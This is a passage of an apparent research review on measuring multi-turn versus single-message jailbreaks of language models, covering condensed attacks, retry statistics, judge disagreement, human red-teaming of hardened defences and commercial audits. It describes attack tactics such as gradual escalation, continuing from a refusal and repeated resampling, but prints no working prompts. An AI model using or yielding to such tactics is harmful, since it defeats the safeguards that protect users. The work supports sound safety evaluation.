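Six of the twelve pairings of a method with a model did better than the original conversation, and six did worse. The average gain is 1.8 points. On two further sets of attack conversations, the average gains, calculated the same way, are 2.6 and 5.9 points. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might be unable to pick the best method for each case. Even without that advantage, their results suggest that a successful conversation keeps most of its effectiveness when it is condensed into a single message.

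The severity of the replies changed more than the success rate. The judge, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success. In ten of the twelve pairings, the condensed message received the maximum score less often than the original conversation. With GPT-4o mini, the share of maximum scores dropped from 31.7 percent to between 15.6 and 22.9 percent. A condensed attack may therefore succeed as often but produce less of what the attacker wanted.

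The original conversations were also at a disadvantage. The people who wrote them had adapted each message to the replies they were getting, and a replayed script can't adapt to a new target. The judge also scored only the last reply, which can miss a jailbreak earlier in the conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) measured how often this happens with four other multi-turn attacks. Among conversations in which a judge saw a jailbreak at some point, 4 to 38 percent ended on a reply that the same judge did not count as a jailbreak, depending on the attack, the judge and the set of goals.

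Ha and colleagues report that some tactics depend on conversation, such as telling the model to continue from its own refusal or inventing a moral dilemma, but their experiment provides little evidence for this. Eighteen conversations used the continue-from-refusal tactic. When they were condensed into one message, the score fell from at least 0.75 to 0 in one case and rose by at least 0.75 in two. Among the 77 conversations with a moral dilemma, the score fell that sharply in 4 and rose that sharply in 13. An attack that refers back to a refusal still plausibly needs a refusal to refer to.

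The paper also reports that condensed attacks get past filters more easily, but this too holds only when the best result from the three methods is counted for each conversation. Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, rated 66.1 percent of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6 to 58.5 percent of the messages from any one method. The filter apparently detects attacks somewhat more easily when all the suspicious material is in one place.

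*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a much larger effect of format, in the other direction. It presented the same material either as one continuous user message or as a simulated dialogue with alternating user and assistant turns. The single message scored 29.0 percent on the paper's measure of high-severity success, and the dialogue scored 90.0 percent. In Bullwinkel's Crescendo experiment, by contrast, pasting a whole conversation into one user message made little difference on two versions of a small Llama model. The studies used different attacks and models, so both results could be correct.

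One possible explanation is that text labelled as the model's own influences some models more than others. The M2S experiment can't settle this, because its condensed messages had no assistant replies. In *ContextualJailbreak* the attacker writes the assistant's side of the dialogue, as programmers often can when they send the whole history to the model with each request.

### Length, order and build-up

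If splitting an attack across several messages sometimes helps, the cause could be the length of the conversation or the way the attacker arranges it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *SoK*. They made the same forbidden requests to four models in three ways: directly, by repeating the request with small changes after each refusal, and by starting with safe related topics and escalating. The last two methods produced conversations of comparable length.

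On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12 percent of the time, repetition 18 percent and escalation 71 percent. The other models showed the same pattern, with rates of 5, 9 and 44 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, for example. Extra turns by themselves added little. But the repeated requests also filled the history with refusals, and on Wolf's account each refusal makes the next one more likely. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether escalation works because it builds towards the goal or because it gives the model nothing to refuse on the way.

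A further experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of arrangement. They put a fixed number of auxiliary questions before each forbidden request and varied only the harmfulness and order of these questions. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded in 82 percent of cases when the questions grew more harmful, 48 percent when their order was random, and 46 percent when all were mild. On Vicuna 7B, an older open model, success fell from 96 percent with increasingly harmful questions to 24 percent with a random order, but mild questions worked as well as increasingly harmful ones. On Mistral and Qwen2, every arrangement succeeded at least 90 percent of the time, so any differences could only be small. Arrangement evidently matters for some models, but its effect varies between them.

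*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) adds that a message the model would refuse early in a conversation may work after enough preparation. Successful five-turn attacks typically opened with safe messages and became more harmful later. The comparison is between successful and failed conversations, so the messages differ in content as well as position.

The largest reported advantage for extra turns comes from *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attack conversations of two to six turns. These conversations succeeded more often than single-message attacks on the same goals, and the margin grew with the number of turns. The researchers then looked at the five kinds of harm for which single messages worked worst. In one of them, six-turn conversations had a success rate 44.8 percentage points higher than single messages.

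The way the benchmark was built makes this gap hard to interpret. The researchers trained language models to write attack conversations, tested them on four open models, and kept those that succeeded in at least three-quarters of the model-judge pairings. They also rewrote some borderline cases and kept the ones that then passed. The single-message attacks came from a different program, ADV-LLM, and did not have to pass this test. Selecting only the conversations for success in this way makes conversational attacks look more effective than they are. Focusing on the categories with the lowest single-message scores exaggerates the gap further, because some of those scores will be low by chance.

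Song and colleagues describe each group's length as the number of turns "required for a successful jailbreak", but their program drew three lengths at random for each goal and asked for a conversation of each length. This procedure doesn't test whether a six-turn success would also have worked in three turns, or in one. The comparison therefore shows that many six-turn attacks succeed where one particular kind of single-message attack fails, but not that the goals needed six turns.

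A smaller test in the same paper avoids the selection. The researchers used their trained models to turn 50 new harmful requests into conversations and kept the failures. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original single messages succeeded 8.0 percent of the time, conversations of two to six turns 20.8 percent, and conversations of seven to ten turns 14.8 percent. For Qwen3 8B the figures were 8.0, 14.8 and 16.8 percent, and for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 14.0, 16.8 and 17.8 percent.

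These gains of 3 to 13 points are far below 44.8. They may still overstate the advantage of conversations, since a trained attacker wrote the conversations while the single messages were the original requests. The benchmark's own conversations succeeded against the same Llama model on the first try 63 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the judge. Different goals may explain part of the gap between that and 20.8 percent, but the gap gives an idea of how much the selection could matter.

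### How many messages a repeated attack needs

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how much of a finished attack conversation an attacker needs to repeat. They take an attack of T messages, keep only the last k attacker messages, and send those in a new conversation, where the target model writes new replies. They don't change the wording of the messages they keep, which avoids a weakness of M2S, where condensing an attack also rewrites it.

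If the original attack reached a score s, and the replay of the last k messages reaches s_k, the effective horizon is

k* = min{k : s_k ≥ s − ε}

where ε is the drop in score that the researchers are willing to tolerate. Dividing k* by T gives a ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the replay needed every message, and a lower ratio means that the attacker could have dropped the opening.

One five-message attack in the paper moved from a neutral question about economic inequality to a request for remarks that demean poor people. A judge rated the five replies 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 is a full success. The last message scored only 4 when replayed alone, but 5 when replayed with the message before it, so the final request needed just one of the four earlier messages to succeed fully. The effective horizon is therefore 2, and the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4.

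The researchers measured this for two automated attacks, each limited to five turns. X-Teaming, which searches for a working conversation as it goes, attacked Llama 3.3 70B. TROJail, a small model trained to attack, targeted Llama 3.1 8B. For successful two-message attacks, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-message attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so 54 percent of these X-Teaming attacks and 64 percent of these TROJail attacks worked with the last message alone. For longer attacks, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6.

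X-Teaming produced few successful five-turn attacks on the first sample of 200 harmful goals, so the researchers ran it again on 1,500 goals. This gave 111 such attacks, with an average ratio of 0.512, or just over two and a half of the five messages. The result was similar for failed five-turn attempts with a best score of 4, where a little over half of the messages were enough to reach 4 again.

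These ratios are less reliable the more a model's replies vary from one run to the next. Wei, Lee and Erichson describe one replay for each length and say that repeated replays could make the estimates more robust. Because the definition uses the shortest version that works, one lucky success at a shorter length is enough to lower the ratio, and each shorter version tried adds another chance of that happening.

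To see how large this effect can be, suppose that a full five-message attack works 90 percent of the time when replayed, and that any shortened version works only 30 percent of the time. The omitted messages matter, since they triple the chance of success. But if a researcher replays each length once, the last message alone will work in 30 percent of cases, and the last two will be the shortest version that works in another 21 percent. Across all five lengths, the average ratio is 0.54, about what the study found.

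The real attacks may not behave like the invented ones. If the target's replies hardly vary, a single replay is enough, and bad luck can also make a short version fail when it usually works. To rule out the invented case, the researchers would have to replay every length many times, including the full attack, and compare the success rates. If every replay of an attack fails, the attack has no effective horizon and so can't raise the average. For now, the study shows that a shortened attack can often succeed at least once, but the average ratio is probably too low as a measure of what an attacker needs to succeed reliably.

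### Finding an attack and repeating it

Wei, Lee and Erichson state explicitly that even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how hard the attack was to find. The three messages that the five-message attack could do without may have taught the attacker how the target responds, and so led to the two that worked. M2S has the same limit, because each condensed message started as a conversation in which a skilled person had already succeeded.

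*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) offers direct evidence that a turn can help the attacker without affecting the target. Its automated attacker deletes each refused message and the refusal from the conversation but keeps a record of what went wrong. Removing either the deletion or the record lowered the attack's performance to the same level. A small attacking model with the record outperformed larger ones without it. The failed attempts are no longer in the target's context, so a replay of the finished conversation would omit them, even though the attacker relied on them.

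Other attacks may not need the conversation even for the search. *PsychJail* (2026) trained a model to persuade its target over as many as five turns. Against each of the four targets, the median success came on the first turn, and the average turn of success was between 1.20 and 1.37. Most of the later turns came after the target had complied, so counting these as five-turn attacks would credit those turns with successes the first message had already achieved.

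A developer can test whether a model resists known attacks by condensing them into single messages, which will reveal a good share of the danger. Testing whether someone could find a new attack requires letting an adaptive attacker converse with the model, because a fixed list of single messages leaves out what the attacker would learn during the conversation.

The difference also affects what a defence can achieve. Suppose a customer of the refund agent spends twenty messages finding a story about a slow courier that gets it to make an exception to the thirty-day rule, and then posts the last two messages on a forum. A limit of ten messages per conversation might have stopped that customer, or at least forced a fresh start, but it would not stop people who copy the two messages from the forum.

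## How much extra tries and scoring rules contribute to multi-turn results

An attacker who sends five messages gets five replies, and any of them may contain what the attacker wants. A conversation can therefore beat a single message just by offering more chances, even if it does nothing to weaken the model. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

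1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 40 percent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1 percent chance per try, which grows to about 60 percent over 90 tries even though no single try becomes more effective.

### Why an average hides the effect of retries

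The formula describes one request, but a benchmark reports an average over many, and requests with the same average can respond to retries very differently. In each row of this invented example, a single try succeeds 5 percent of the time on average:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
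| 100% for one request in twenty, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, ten tries succeed on 65 percent of the vulnerable requests, or 33 percent of all requests, and no number of tries can raise the overall success rate above 50 percent. For a given single-try average, retries help most when every request has the same chance of success. A researcher who knows only that average can't tell which row applies.

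Real models seem to be closer to the second row than the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) made 100 tries at each harmful behaviour and found that the tries never succeeded for many behaviours but succeeded almost every time for others. A statistical model that gave every behaviour some chance of success fitted these results badly, so the researchers added a group of behaviours with no chance of success.

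Uneven odds across requests also affect how quickly the average success rate rises with more tries. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that repeatedly sends randomly altered versions of a request, and found that its success rate grew regularly enough to forecast from a tenth of the samples. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance of failure on any one request falls exponentially with the number of tries, as the formula predicts. The average over requests often improves more slowly because the requests with the smallest odds of success take the most tries.

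The chance of success over repeated tries also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its replies vary. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models, 49 times at each of 49 settings. On average, a single try succeeded about 20 percent of the time except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before.

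Retries can produce a high success rate without any jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times at a common default temperature, 50 percent of the requests succeeded at least once, according to a judge model. One researcher who read the replies informally estimated about 42 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a different set of 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83 percent. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model. The 83 percent figure overstates the danger because some of the 160 requests were harmless, including one for tips on adult dating apps. Still, a new attack that gets 50 tries per request should have to outperform sending the plain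 request 50 times.

### Five conversational attacks on the same budget

*MT-JailBench* applied this reasoning to multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five published attacks in one program and tried each on 159 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Two of the attacks were Crescendo and X-Teaming. Of the other three, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door plan a series of messages that move closer in meaning to the goal, and ActorBreaker builds the conversation around people or things connected with the goal. The targets were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3.

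Every conversation could last up to five turns, but the attacks differed in how often they could retry a message or start again. In the first setting, each attack kept roughly its original limits and could make up to 50 exchanges with the target, so X-Teaming could try up to ten plans and ActorBreaker up to five. In the second, each attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not start over with a new plan.

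The researchers also varied the judge. They first counted successes according to the judge that each attack normally uses, and then counted only those that three judges all accepted. Two of these judges, taken from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, answer yes or no. The third, which the other three attacks already used, scores replies from 1 to 5. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Attack on GPT-5 | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, all judges | 10 exchanges, all judges |
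|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo in the first column, with a success rate of 81.1 percent compared with 24.1 percent. The smaller budget cuts Chain of Attack's rate to 45.9 percent, and requiring all three judges to agree cuts it further to 11.3 percent. The same changes lower Crescendo's rate only to 18.3 percent, and it moves from last place to second. In the last column, Crescendo succeeds on about 29 behaviours and Chain of Attack on about 18. Chance could explain part of that difference, but Chain of Attack no longer has its original 57-point lead.

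The extra exchanges helped less than the retry formula would suggest. Fifty exchanges allow roughly five runs of ten. If X-Teaming had the same 31.8 percent chance of success on every behaviour in each run, five independent runs would succeed on 85 percent of behaviours, but the attack reached 56.6 percent. The same calculation for ActorBreaker gives 56 percent, but it reached 35.2 percent. We would expect such gaps if GPT-5 resists some behaviours however often the attack restarts. The calculation is rough, though, because the two settings also differ in other limits.

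The larger budget did not improve Crescendo's results on GPT-5, and on GPT-4o Crescendo scored 5 points higher with the smaller budget. The different retry rules may explain that difference, or it may be chance. If it is chance, other differences of about 5 points are also weak evidence.

With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo had the highest success rates on the other three models, at 45.9 to 67.3 percent, and X-Teaming came second on each. These two attacks write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. In another test on GPT-4o, the researchers replaced the part of Crescendo that writes messages with the equivalent parts of the other attacks, and its success rate fell substantially. Changing how it revised messages or decided when to retry had less effect.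 Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two leading attacks may do better because they use the target's replies more.

All five attacks are conversations, so these results cannot show whether any of them would beat single messages on an equal budget.

### Why judges disagree

Foot-in-the-Door lost the largest share of its successes when all three judges had to agree. Its success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1 to 12.0 percent, even with 50 exchanges. Chain of Attack's judge is also lenient, but it counted fewer than half as many Foot-in-the-Door successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack can overfit to that attack and inflate its success rate.

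Requiring all three judges to agree can still give the wrong count. Adding a judge to such a rule can lower the count but never raise it, and a strict judge may reject real successes. All three judges were also GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share some mistakes.

The judge can also affect when the conversation ends. If an attack stops as soon as its own judge scores a reply as a success, a lenient judge may end the conversation at a weak reply, when another turn might have produced one that all three judges would accept. The last two columns may therefore underrate the attacks that came with lenient judges.

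Judges' results differ partly because they use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of scoring eight attacks on three small models. For attacks that translate a request into a less common language, the measured success rate was 96.0 percent with a program that looked only for refusal phrases, 62.7 percent with a trained classifier, and 2.7 percent with a model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 contained no refusal but merely translated the request back into English, which doesn't help the attacker.

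None of the three methods was always the strictest. For an attack called DeepInception, which asks for nested fictional scenes, the success rate was zero according to the classifier and 37.3 percent according to the model that rated specificity. It is hard to know which method is wrong without a set of replies that people have labelled carefully.

The more tries an attack gets, the more a judge's false positives can inflate its success rate. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed replies and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for 39.5 percent of goals after 50 failed tries at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adjusted several attacks' success rates by the share of reported successes that were genuine. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling, which depends on many tries, fell from the highest success rate to the lowest.

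Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors on a test with one try per goal:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. Suppose two systems both have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. If it correctly labels 90 percent of the successes on the first system and mislabels 30 percent of the failures, it will report a success rate of 60 percent. If those shares are 76 and 16 percent on the second system, it will report 46 percent, and the first system will appear much less safe even though the true success rates are the same.

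A judge may also make different mistakes when scoring the end of a long conversation than when scoring the answer to a single message. For example, it may give credit for harmful material that an earlier reply supplied. Using the same judge for both formats makes the comparison fair only if someone has also checked its errors on each.

### Conversations against single messages

In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) had one language model rewrite a harmful request and send it to the target. After each refusal, the attacking model used the reply to write a follow-up, until it succeeded or ran out of turns. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 86 percent of requests with up to five turns and 35 percent with only one. The researchers attribute the difference to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies, and suggest that a longer exchange weakens the model's defences.

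But the longer version also had up to five chances to succeed. If each request had an independent 35 percent chance of working on every try, sending five separate single messages would succeed on 88 percent of requests. If the same 35 percent of requests always worked and the others never did, five tries would still succeed on only 35 percent. The paper does not report a test with five separate messages, so the conversation could explain the whole 51-point gap or none of it.

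*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) gave the single-message attacker a better chance. The study trained a small model to persuade a larger agent to misuse its tools, for example by revealing private data. Software checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, so the result didn't depend on a judge's reading of a reply. One version of the attacker could send only one message but was allowed more text, while the other could take up to three turns. Each version was trained for its own format.

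On the hardest tasks, peak success was 73.1 percent with one message and 77.4 percent with up to three turns. The multi-turn attacker could make more calls to the target but scored only 4.3 points higher, equal to about two tasks in a test set of 41. The single-message attacker settled on messages of about 70 tokens, though it had room for longer ones. Some of the difference may be luck, since these are each version's highest scores during training. The result is also weak evidence about attacks longer than three turns, but within that limit, a well-trained single-message attacker could do nearly as well.

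Retries helped the trained attacker less than its average success rate suggests. In the main test, 67.0 percent of its attempts succeeded. If the odds had been equal on every task, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded on almost every task, but the actual figure was 80.4 percent. On tasks where the attacker succeeded, its first success took an average of 1.3 attempts. It therefore solved most tasks almost immediately and made little progress on the rest, similar to the split among behaviours in *Depth, Not Breadth*.

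*Not All Turns Matter* compared more attacks, with one attempt per goal and at most five turns per conversation. It adjusted the single-turn methods to make roughly as many calls to the target as the conversational ones. The best single-turn method, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 40.9 percent of the time on average across three target models and three sets of requests. X-Teaming, the best conversational method that needed no training, averaged 38.4 percent, and Crescendo averaged 28.7 percent. With similar numbers of calls, conversational attacks had no general advantage in this comparison.

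The averages hide large differences between the target models. On Qwen2.5 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 71 percent of the time and ActorAttack, which Zhang and colleagues call ActorBreaker, 37 percent. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the order reversed, with AutoDAN-Turbo at 4 percent and ActorAttack at 35 percent. No single-turn method exceeded 6 percent on that model. The models that wrote the attacks may explain part of the reversal, since the conversational methods used GPT-4o while AutoDAN-Turbo used a much smaller Qwen model. But they can't explain all of it, because ActorAttack did worse on Qwen2.5 despite its stronger attacking model.

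Trained conversational attackers did far better, averaging 65 to 87 percent. The highest figures came from the paper's own attacker, which was trained against most of the tested models using scores from the same judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, its averages were 78 to 81 percent, still about twice those of any untrained conversational method. The comparison did not include a single-message attacker with the same training, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from conversation. In Nellessen and Kachman's study, where single-message and conversational attackers both had such training, the gap was small.

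*Not All Turns Matter* also cites a 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues, which argued that multi-turn attacks that make their request directly often gain about as much as resending a single message. That argument fits the results for *AutoAdv* better than those for gpt-oss-20b, where a conversation seems to help in a way that repeated single messages do not.

### What a fair comparison has to keep equal

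The most basic requirement is to use the same goals in both formats, because some goals are much easier to achieve than others. The goals must also be harmful enough that the model should refuse. Otherwise, a model that answers a harmless question will look unsafe.

The number of calls to the target is harder to match, because researchers count attempts in different ways. In *MultiBreak*, Song and colleagues gave single messages and conversations one attempt each, but a six-turn attempt calls the target six times. Chouldechova and colleagues found an even larger mismatch in a comparison of two single-message methods. One had an 89 percent success rate, based on the best of 392 replies, and the other had 31 percent, based on one reply. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 percent of the time.

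Changing the number of replies allowed per goal can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues first gave DeepInception one reply per goal and a rewriting attack up to 25. The rewriting attack scored 64 percent and DeepInception 32 percent. When they limited both to five replies, DeepInception scored 66 percent and the rewriting attack 16 percent. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

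Two attacks that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of compute, because the target processes a longer context in later turns and some attacks use other models to write or score messages. The effective horizon also excludes the calls spent on finding an attack.

Multi-turn experiments need a separate control for the feedback an attacker gets from the target's replies. *Not All Turns Matter* ran PAIR, an attack that revised its message up to five times based on those replies, without showing the target the earlier attempts. Comparing this setup with an ordinary conversation would help separate the effect of the attacker's learning from the effect of the conversation history on the target.

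A tester could do this with the refund agent by choosing 100 late claims and allowing ten calls for each. In the first condition, the attacker writes ten separate messages in advance. In the second, the attacker still starts a new conversation for each message but can read the agent's last refusal before writing the next one. In the third, the attacker holds two conversations of five messages each and can also read the replies. If equally capable attackers write the messages in each condition, the tester could estimate the value of feedback by comparing the first two conditions, and the value of continuing a conversation by comparing the last two.

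The tester would also have to use the same judge and stopping rule in all three conditions. For the refund agent, the account records show whether the agent issued a forbidden refund, so all three conditions can use the same evidence. When a model has to judge the replies, Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different model from the judge that guided the attack. The tester should also decide whether an attack stops at its first success and whether a success at any point counts. If success on any of a conversation's five replies counts, but only the last reply counts in the single-message test, the conversation has more chances to produce both real successes and false alarms.

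### Success under a realistic budget

Matching budgets helps explain why an attack works, but real attackers can keep trying until they succeed or run out of budget, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) points out. If each attempt to get a forbidden refund has a 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The marketplace loses the same amount whether the customer gradually persuaded the agent or just kept asking.

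Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at several limits on the number of tries, so that readers can see how often a single try succeeds and how quickly the risk grows with more tries. STING, a framework for testing tool-using agents, provides a related measure, the time to first success.

Retries also help more when the attacker can recognise a success. A customer knows when a refund has arrived, but someone who has collected 50 conflicting answers to a dangerous technical question may be unable to tell which one is correct. The realistic number of tries depends on the service. If a developer suspends accounts after ten refusals and new accounts are hard to open, the success rate within ten tries matters most. For an openly released model that people can run on their own computers, the developer can't enforce such a limit, so the rate after thousands of tries matters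 more.

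## Audits of commercial chat models with single messages and with conversations

Audits measure how often attacks succeed on commercial models or on defences that developers regard as strong. They cover more systems, and newer ones, than the controlled experiments researchers run to isolate the effect of a conversation. However, auditors rarely use the same goals, number of tries and judge for single messages as for conversations.

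### Human red-teamers against hardened models

In 2024, developers tested their defences mainly with automated attacks that sent a single message. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, retested four of those defences with experienced human red-teamers from Scale AI, who could hold a conversation with the model.

All four defences used Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET rely on circuit breakers, the form of training that Bullwinkel and colleagues later tested with Crescendo, and CYGNET is a closed model from the company Gray Swan. LAT trains a model to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its activations. DERTA trains it to refuse even when it has already begun a harmful reply. The attacks succeeded on these shares of 240 HarmBench behaviours:

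| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The results of automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' paper, and their tests may have used a different system prompt. Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks themselves on the other three defences.

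The paper's abstract says that humans succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences with reported attack success rates in single digits under automated attack. This description fits LAT and CYGNET best. Humans succeeded only 51.7 percent of the time against RR, and automated attacks had already broken DERTA on two-thirds of the behaviours.

The human red-teamers had several advantages besides conversation. Each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour, could send any number of messages, and could switch between three temperature settings. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The automated attacks ran with their default settings, although two could use the model's internal parameters, which the humans could not see.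 Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

About 92 percent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviours took more than one turn. The red-teamers may not have needed the extra turns, though, because nobody asked them to attempt the same behaviours with one message. Li and colleagues suggested that future work condense the conversations into single messages. Ha and colleagues did this with the study's 537 released conversations and found that the condensed versions succeeded about as often on other models. Much of the humans' advantage may therefore have come from their skill in finding an attack.

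Differences in judging can't explain the gap, because human attacks were judged more strictly. A human attack counted only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o all accepted it, and GPT-4o rejected 6 to 12 percent of the attacks that people had approved. An automated attack needed the approval of only GPT-4o and one person.

The two kinds of test also ranked the defences differently. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but human red-teamers broke it more often than RR. In a survey after the tests, some red-teamers reported that RR responded to forbidden topics with gibberish and never recovered, so they had to start again. They also found it hard to get LAT to answer after a refusal, but they could persuade DERTA to. These are a few people's impressions, but they fit Wolf's account of refusals in the history. Some of the same red-teamers complained that the hardened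 models refused harmless questions too.

Gray Swan's chat website ended a conversation as soon as CYGNET's circuit breaker detected harmful content, but its programming interface let the user continue. Li and colleagues used the programming interface and counted only the 169 successes that came before any detection. Including later successes would have added 17 behaviours and raised the success rate from 70.4 to 77.5 percent, so ending the conversation on detection would have stopped relatively few of these attacks.

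The researchers also tested machine unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to withhold it. Human red-teamers recovered answers to biology questions 25.6 percentage points more often than all six automated attacks combined. The test had only 43 questions, however, and the red-teamers spent 240 hours on it in total. They worked without the 30-minute limit because they had found the task too technical to finish in that time.

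The released dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), contains 2,912 prompts, about five per conversation. Li and colleagues removed the models' replies and the most sensitive attacks before publishing it.

### Cisco's audits of open and closed models

The networking company Cisco carried out two larger audits. The first, which Cybersecurity Dive dates to November 2025, covered eight openly released models. According to Cisco, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks, and their success rate reached 92.78 percent against Mistral Large-2.

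The second audit, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It reports results for 30,090 single-turn prompts, or 2,006 per model, and for 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single messages and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent for conversations. The table gives both rates for ten of the models, along with a calculated rate for five separate messages.

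| Model | Single messages | Conversations | At least one success in five messages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% | 75% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% | 88% |
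| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | 99% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's single-turn rate doesn't reliably predict its rate in conversations. The rank correlation between the two rates is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. It is 0.6 for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok without reasoning and Nova Micro, which include some of the most striking results, and 0.47 for all ten models in the table. The report's text also limits the other five models' single-turn rates to narrow enough ranges to show that the correlation for all 15 is between 0.31 and 0.68.

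Most of the disagreement comes from Amazon's three Nova models, which did much worse on single messages than in conversations. Among the other seven models in the table, the correlation rises to 0.86. For these models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, single-turn results predicted fairly well which would do worst in conversations, but not how badly they would do.

Small differences in rank also mean little. Each model faced an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, so a rate near 12 percent has a sampling error of about 3 points either way. Seven of the 15 models had conversational rates between 11 and 17 percent, and another run could easily rank them differently. The uncertainty is greater if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

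### What else changed between Cisco's two tests

Conley and Chang do not describe matching the goals of the single messages to those of the conversations, and they report different categories for each. In the single-turn test, attacks succeeded most often for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The categories for conversations included murder, bomb threats and getting a model to reveal its prompt. Across the 15 models, attacks in conversations succeeded 61.3 percent of the time for murder and 3.7 percent for bomb threats. With differences this large, a different mix of goals could greatly change a model's overall attack success rate even if the model handled conversations in the same way.

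Many of the single messages also used a jailbreak technique, such as impersonation or paraphrase, and the Cisco team had chosen prompts partly because they tended to succeed. Conley and Chang therefore warn that their rates do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Differences between the tests explain the Nova results more easily than a protective effect of conversation does. An attacker in a conversation can open with the best available single message, so if both tests had the same goals and judge, a capable attacker should do at least about as well in the conversation. On these models, however, the success rate was 26 to 35 points lower in conversations. Perhaps the conversational attacker began with mild questions and never tried the techniques these models were most vulnerable to, or perhaps its goals were harder. Either way, a low conversational success rate in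 this audit doesn't show that a model is safe from someone who combines the two approaches.

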